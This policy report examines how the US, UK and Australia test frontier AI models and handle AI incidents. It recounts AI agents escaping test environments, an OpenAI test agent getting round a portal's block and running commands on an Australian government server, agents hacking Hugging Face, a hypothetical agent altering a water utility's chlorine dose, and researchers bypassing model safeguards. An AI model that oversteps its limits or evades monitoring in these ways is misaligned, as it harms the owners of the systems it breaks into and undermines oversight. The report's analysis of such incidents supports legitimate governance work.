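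The executive order reduced NIST's role to being consulted, and NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs. OpenAI objected, arguing, according to Horizon, that a civilian agency should do the evaluations and that CAISI should have a more central role. The company also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. OpenAI has an interest in who examines its models. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the new framework may face more probing questions about how they design and train their models.

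But there are good reasons for a civilian tester that are unrelated to OpenAI's interests. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. A civilian institute can publish its findings and work openly with institutes abroad, as CAISI already does in the Network.

The case for the NSA rests on its technical skill and access to classified information. Horizon says the agency has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent. Gottheimer argues against leaving testing to outside organisations, which he says lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

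CAISI is also in poor shape. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. It has stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicise the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money.

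The agencies could share the work, as they did in TRAINS. NSA staff could run the tests that need classified material, while the civilian centre designed the other tests, dealt with companies and published what it could. Gottheimer's bill would instead have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA review the models. Horizon mentions the Energy Department's laboratories as another option, because they have classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Whichever plan Congress prefers, a centre with so little money and no permanent director would struggle to lead the work.

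### Oversight by Congress and the public

Hickok mainly criticizes the limited oversight and disclosure after a test. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor). In her account, it also leaves no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Some of a developer's own staff, and many of the security professionals who protect American infrastructure, might not learn how a model scored because they lack clearance.

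Defenders of the order can reply that Congress keeps its existing powers, and that its intelligence committees already oversee the NSA behind closed doors. The order also allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Since the scheme is voluntary, a company that distrusts it can stay out.

The last answer is weaker than it looks, because the government has other ways to put pressure on a company. The administration has already used export controls to require Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. Closed briefings are a better safeguard, but they inform only a few members of Congress. An annual count of the models tested and designated would give the public some basis for judging the programme, and an adversary would probably learn little from it.

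### Where an incident report goes

The order does not require incident reporting. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, which means formal reports to an authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments meant to prevent harm.

Suppose a developer in California is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment, reaches the control system of a water utility in New York State and changes the chlorine dose. An operator notices and corrects the dose before anyone is hurt. Four sets of reporting rules could apply.

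| Who receives the report | Who must or may report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier AI developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery |
| An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Large frontier AI developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred |
| CISA | Infrastructure operators that its rule covers | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment |
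| CAISSI and the NSA | Organisations that train or test AI agents | A "control incident" or near miss | None; voluntary |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. A developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators to report to CISA, but only once CISA's final rule is in force.

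California's definition is narrower than its name suggests. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The chlorine incident probably meets none of these tests unless the agent deceived its developer while escaping, so the state's emergency office might never hear about it.

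Federal agencies filled part of this gap on 16 October, but only with advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The chlorine case fits this definition easily, and the document gives unauthorised manipulation of physical equipment as an example. The case would not count if an attacker had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent would then have been acting on instructions. An event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target.

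According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA an account of what the agent did without permission and why. It should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even those it only passed through. A developer that followed this advice would tell the water utility directly. But OpenAI and other firms often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

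### Who acts after the report

All ten October practices are steps for the organisation that runs the agent. They help a developer shut down the agent and preserve evidence, but a utility would still need to know which agency takes charge.

The federal plan for AI incident response is still in preparation. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST has since held a workshop with more than 400 participants and drawn up a road map (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). It will revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended behaviour. Workshop participants asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, and warned that an AI agent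 might cause damage faster than people could react. In October, Clayton named two central priorities for his task force: how AI companies report incidents, and how industry and government then respond, which strongly suggests that there was no settled procedure for either.

Clayton's own example shows how officials manage without one. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said, "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there" and help those affected. Contacting the company directly can work when it cooperates and the government is the victim. It would work less well if an incident affected forty small utilities on a holiday weekend. Clayton also said the task force was considering mandatory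 reporting.

CISA is the natural agency to take charge because it coordinates security guidance across 16 critical infrastructure sectors. But by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA is also not on the new task force, and that experts fear the group will therefore have trouble working with infrastructure operators. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal that would expand CISA's role by making the AI industry itself a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency.

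The AI Action Plan also proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Many American industries already have a centre like this, through which companies warn each other about threats. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI version, which would share information on threats to and from AI across all infrastructure sectors. It still appears to be only a proposal. If created, it could tell other water companies which controllers the agent had attacked, but it could not order the developer to switch the agent off.

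Such a centre would also depend on companies' willingness to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives them legal protection when they exchange information about threats, was due to expire in December 2026. On 12 November the task force discussed ways for infrastructure operators to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The national agencies have a more familiar job when human attackers use AI. On 13 November the FBI warned of criminals using ARTEX, a tool that automates break-ins. In some cases the FBI saw, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. CISA followed with an emergency bulletin on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026) describes the FBI's 90-day campaign, in which all 55 of its field offices advise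 organisations from large companies to county governments. Named agencies with staff nearby are accountable for this advice, but it did not come especially quickly, as attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

### The four questions, level by level

In the United States, the parts of government that hold classified information mostly can't compel AI developers to report. The NSA has the threat intelligence and the classified benchmark, but it depends on developers to volunteer their models. California and New York can seek penalties from developers that fail to report, but they have no intelligence service to determine whether an incident is part of something larger. The order's one coercive section directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into computers, so it helps only after the harm has occurred.

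Accountability also varies. CISA and the FBI publish advice under their own names, and Congress can question them about it. The NSA director is much less accountable for his designations, because the order creates no right enforceable in court and the public can't see the standard he applies. Local knowledge comes from the field offices, the states and the utilities, and the national agencies need it most when deciding which plant to help first.

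Other countries, like anyone else, may copy the October definitions and practices at no cost, and the warnings about ARTEX apply to organisations worldwide. The benchmark and the reports themselves are not as freely available. If the agent in the example had reached a water utility in another country, none of the laws in the table would have required the developer to tell that country's government.

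## The United Kingdom: a national evaluator that depends on American models

Britain has a much better-funded civilian institute than the United States, but no major AI developer. Its AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, and developers voluntarily give it access to many of them before release. In April 2026 this access gave Britain a quick independent account of a model that worried governments around the world. By September the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from the institute.

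### The simulated attack on a company network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute published its findings six days later. No other government body outside the United States had access to the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a single skill, while a real attack involves dozens of linked steps across many machines.

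The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

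The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could also be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

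A second simulation, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to a water utility because it includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the machinery. Weeks later, in May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

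The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The more important finding is that a model completed Cooling Tower at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching another company's April result about a month later.

### Turning the result into advice

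The institute's report ended by briefly advising organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It referred readers for further advice to the NCSC, the national cyber agency, which runs the Cyber Essentials scheme for protection against common threats. The institute and the NCSC also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) called on AI companies to work with the government.

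Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on the new models. She said many basic precautions would make the models' new abilities less effective. She left further regulation to each sector's authorities, which she thought were best placed to know the risks.

This advice was hardly new, and a hospital needed no knowledge of Mythos to follow it. But many public bodies could not easily do so. A government review cited by PoliticsHome found that 28% of systems in central government departments in 2024 were "legacy technologies", slightly more than the year before. The share ranged from 10 to 50% in NHS trusts and from 10 to 70% in police forces. An organisation cannot install updates if the maker of its software has stopped issuing them. British banks and other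 businesses could not simply use Mythos to find their own weaknesses either, because the government was still negotiating their access with Anthropic.

Parliament could at least ask who was responsible. On 25 June the Treasury Committee's chair wrote to the NCSC and the Bank of England about frontier models. The committee later published the NCSC's reply of 16 July as *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026). In September the science committee questioned Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

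The institute itself was harder to question. Byrne (2026), the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* on 7 September that the institute had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

The developer decided whether to release a model, so nobody in Britain could be held responsible for that decision. During the Lords debate, one peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister did not confirm or deny this, but repeated that the institute had tested the models and that the government had given advice.

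### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The peer who opened the questioning in the Lords said the company had been given less than 90 minutes.

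According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the letter came after another American company warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, which gave them access to the model's full hacking abilities. Another peer in the Lords debate saw no hidden agenda and pointed out that American companies had lost access to the models too.

The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. In three published opinions, the latest from 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer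 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The legal theory may affect Britain for longer than the letter does. If letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export, so is letting a foreign institute test one. The US government could then require a licence for each test.

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now supply the model to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The United States lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

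The controls affected allies as well as rivals. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says the European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the directive. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get to test Mythos 5 until September, after months of talks.

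It is not fully clear whether the British institute kept its own access to the models. It had tested both before launch, but the letter's wording covered its British staff, and Anthropic had switched the models off. When peers asked about the institute four days later, the minister mentioned its earlier tests and contact with Washington but did not say whether it could still use the models. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) shows that by late July the institute was testing a form of Mythos 5 that was not on sale, so any interruption lasted no more than about seven weeks. The government's general policy makes it hard to be more exact. In *Grok*, a written answer from March, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary" on the models that the institute was testing or could access.

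### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received the model for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It had also said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It declined to comment on the Financial Times report.

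The reason for withholding the model is not confirmed. A British government source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected Anthropic of acting at the Trump administration's request. Officials also feared that the institute would stop getting the most advanced models. They were already worried about this before Mythos 5.1. In August, the newspaper reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

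Anthropic's statement describes who had the model but does not fully explain why the institute was left out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute could test Mythos 5, even though that model had also been limited to selected American organisations. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute had also tested a model from another American company, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

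### The White House request and its reversal

The suspicions looked more plausible on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026).

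The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Such a policy seems to conflict with the institute's early tests of Mythos 5 and Astra, unless American testers had gone first. The request makes it more likely, but does not prove, that Washington was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1.

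Within three weeks the administration reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them, so the announcement does not show whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

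| Model | What is known of the institute's access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in April; findings published six days after the announcement |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tested before the June launch; access unclear after 12 June; testing Mythos 5 in late July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before public release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not tested before release on 1 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Subject to the reported White House request; outcome not public |
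| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October |

### Would a British model help?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had already called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Britain could respond by building more of its own technology. The government has promised £1.6 billion for this: £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips.

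Others want a British model. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". RUSI mentions a separate plan by an industry group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK.

A capable British model would have given users a fallback in June, but it would not have helped the AI Security Institute find out what Mythos 5.1 could do. The institute needs to test the models that attackers may use, and attackers in Britain and abroad will pick whichever model works best. The minister's case for the spending was broader. She wanted Britain to supply technologies that other countries cannot do without, which might eventually give it bargaining power. That leverage was not enough to prevent the White House's request in September.

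### Access by agreement or by law

Negotiation worked faster, and the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the October reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. But he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Another dispute, even one unrelated to AI, could end the arrangement. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who commented from the American side, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it changed its approach to regulating online speech.

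Some people want firmer guarantees. The peer who raised the weaknesses in the safeguards asked for a law that would let the institute delay or block dangerous launches in Britain. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

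Such a law could have delayed Fable 5 in Britain if the institute had judged its safeguards too weak. It would have done much less about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers and Britain had no launch to block. An American company could also face a British law requiring it to hand over a model and an American order forbidding it to do so. It might then leave the British market, and the United States would have more power over it than Britain would.

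New powers could also make companies less willing to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to general-purpose models, but RUSI says developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The British institute has probably benefited from having no such powers.

RUSI instead proposes shared standards for access that make clear who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and how someone who is refused can object. RUSI thinks a common standard would also help companies resist political pressure, since each would no longer have to negotiate alone. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" on limiting access to advanced models. The senators were concerned with American companies and their customers, but published rules would also help allies such as Britain,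 which could at least see which conditions it had to meet. The administration's existing framework was still secret in September, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups on the left and right had asked for its release.

### Pooling evaluators among middle powers

In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, Reuters reported. The institute already shares its methods through the Network and partnerships with individual countries, according to the technology department (DSIT, 2026). A closer group could divide up the testing of models that are already public, and smaller institutes would learn from British staff.

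But in September Britain already had enough evaluators; it needed a model for them to evaluate, and its partners could not supply one. The American official's explanation to Politico began "they're American companies", a reason that would apply equally to a request from four countries or from ten. A group might bargain better because it represents a larger market, but it might also alarm Washington. McBride suggests that American officials could see a British-led network of institutes, all dependent on early access to American models, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

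Pooling therefore makes the most sense after release and for models that anyone can download. It saves money, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement with the United States.

### The cost of accepting dependence

Britain could also accept that it will sometimes have to wait for access. For a model like Mythos 5.1, the delay may do little immediate harm, since criminals can't buy the model either. The harm grows once other companies catch up, and GPT-5.5's performance in May suggests that this can take only weeks. But the same result shows that the institute can still learn about the danger without access to one developer's model, because a rival model that it can test may pose much the same danger.

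Relying on American tests instead would be riskier. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If Washington shuts the institute out, American officials also lose a skilled second opinion on American models.

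Some British functions depend on Washington more than others. The institute published its main findings on Mythos Preview, so its work depended more on a developer's trust than on state secrets. No British law could guarantee access to the next model, and the institute had no power to stop Fable 5. The NCSC, by contrast, can advise a hospital whether or not Anthropic shares a model, and a minister answers to Parliament for that advice. The NCSC also needs to know which hospitals still run old software, which a foreign evaluator is unlikely to find out for it.

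It would be a mistake for the UK to spend everything on access to models before release. The NCSC can learn from early tests which threats are becoming urgent, but an NHS trust with a small IT team needs help replacing its old systems even if the institute never tests another unreleased model.

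## Australia: the breach of a Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent

In Australia, too, the weak point was an old system. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an ageing government website that published statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. This could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The damage was minor, but the response is unusually well documented. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age, an Australian Computer Society magazine, used them to compile a timeline that in places gives the minute an office learned of the breach.

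### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. When the portal blocked access to certain information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password.

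The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, so accounts that give either date are correct. The tabled papers show that OpenAI's notice reached the government on 10 September, a few days earlier than the mid-September date that the Guardian reported and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) repeated.

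| Time in eastern Australia | What happened | Time since the previous step | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | – | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 days | OpenAI, though Services Australia also missed the break-in |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 days | OpenAI |
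| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 35½ hours | Services Australia |
| 15 September, 5.26 p.m. | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) learns of the breach | 4 days | Services Australia |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 days | Services Australia, ASD and Gallagher's office |
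| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 5 days | The government |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days between the break-in and the announcement, and the government for 14. This split slightly understates the government's share, because its own systems had failed to detect the agent. Albanese said the investigation would look into why they failed.

Services Australia has a public mailbox for tips about security flaws, which its staff check daily. OpenAI's email arrived early on a Thursday, and nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon. Staff began checking the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it with the help of penetration testers, who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

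The portal had therefore stayed online for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's warning. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a new flaw within about 10 hours of its discovery, compared with about two and a half years in the past, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Checking a tip before acting on it makes sense, because anyone can write to a public mailbox. But a statistics website is one of the least disruptive things for a government to switch off for a weekend, and OpenAI had offered evidence and a briefing.

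Offices were also slow to inform each other. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low", and its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, planned to mention it to Gallagher's office at a "regular catchup" on 17 September. Gallagher then asked for an urgent meeting. A written briefing for her on 18 September said the breach had no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government announced plans for a new AI regulator and cited the breach as a reason.

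The low rating was reasonable given what the agent had taken, but it was a poor basis for deciding who needed to know, because it did not reflect that a foreign company's agent had hacked a government server without anyone asking it to.

By 18 September some officials were also worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six incidents in other countries, and an employee in Gallagher's office wondered whether the company would announce this one too. McDonald replied that he would contact OpenAI, and later wrote that he would ask it to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Waiting may have been reasonable because investigators were still reading the logs. But the portal had been offline for three days, and the request is hard to reconcile with the government's later complaint that OpenAI had been slow to disclose the breach.

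### What the agent reached

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company told Information Age that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In his announcement in New York, Albanese confirmed that the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

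OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. The government reached similar conclusions, and Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. The strongest reason to believe these findings is that the portal was separate from the Medicare system and held only aggregated figures, so the agent could have copied everything on it without learning about any one patient. The government has not published the results of its forensic investigation.

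The agent's technique is more worrying than the data it took. It used a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a server, and such a flaw can do much more damage on a server that holds valuable data. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and OpenAI's records could not show whether anyone had.

Albanese said that OpenAI's models may also have visited the websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that these visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The tabled papers show that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, so Marles was right about what it obtained, but that visit was not normal.

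### Which agency had which job

Services Australia administers Medicare payments and ran the portal, so it had to confirm the flaw, decide whether to switch off the website, and repair the code. It was best placed to do this because its staff could read the server's logs and knew who used the statistics. But in 2024, Australia's national audit office found the agency's design for managing and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*.

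ASD is Australia's signals intelligence agency and, like Britain's GCHQ, includes the national cyber security centre. It helped with the forensic work. On 16 September it contacted OpenAI's Australian staff for more context, and it also arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. ASD knows more about foreign hackers than Services Australia could, which would matter if logs showed a second intruder. Its annual threat report in October, covered in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, listed the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing among new threats.

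The National Cyber Security Coordinator, Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, is supposed to make departments work together during an attack. *Australia plans new cybersecurity agency following Medibank and Optus leaks* (Glover, 2023) describes the government's plan to create the post and a supporting office in the Department of Home Affairs after two large data thefts in 2022. McGuinness learned of the Medicare portal breach eight days after Services Australia had read the email, and by then most of the coordination had happened without her.

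The Australian Federal Police investigate a crime only after somebody reports it. In September Albanese said a taskforce would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police. By November the police had received no formal report, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Some journalists concluded that the agent had broken no current law, but the police did not say so. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because no law had been broken, he did not answer directly.

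Gallagher answers to parliament for Services Australia. She tabled the papers after Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked for them. Without them, the public would know that OpenAI took too long but not that the government left the company's warning unread for a day and a half.

### What the AI Safety Institute could add

The Australian AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 inside the industry department. It has A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. InvestorDaily's *Government launches national institute to oversee AI safety* lists serving as a central hub for coordinated government action among its functions. But for nine days after OpenAI's email, nobody told the institute that an AI agent had hacked the government.

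On the afternoon of Saturday 19 September, an adviser in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether Services Australia had involved the institute. McDonald said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying the flaw, fixing it and searching for other damage. He offered to contact the institute the following week, and the adviser suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

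McDonald's priorities were sound. The institute had no access to the server, so calling it on 11 September would probably not have closed the hole any sooner. But the institute could have helped to investigate why the agent tried to get around a refusal, whether the OpenAI models that Australians use every day would do the same, and whether other agents in the same series of tests had visited other Australian websites. Australian evaluators had some relevant experience from helping to run agents through hacking exercises in the Network's third joint test.

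But the institute would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to answer any of these questions. The model was not public, and OpenAI held the record of the model's reasoning and actions. The company could have refused to share either.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it began searching the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other misbehaviour. With that many records, the search could plausibly have taken weeks to find a few minutes of activity on an Australian website. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the agent breaking in, which reflects poorly on the company's monitoring at the time.

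The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to excuse. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reports that OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations by late September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been slower than it would like. He said it had to search huge activity logs and work with the affected organisations, and was prioritising by severity. A portal without patient records would be a low priority on that basis. But the flaw was still open, and OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a two-line warning about it before completing its investigation.

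OpenAI also had a chance to raise the matter in person when Marles met Altman in early September, about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

The way OpenAI notified the government annoyed it almost as much as the delay. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. The choice of mailbox is partly defensible, because Services Australia had set it up to receive reports of security flaws. That channel is reasonable for a researcher who has noticed a weakness, but much less reasonable for a company whose own agent has already exploited it.

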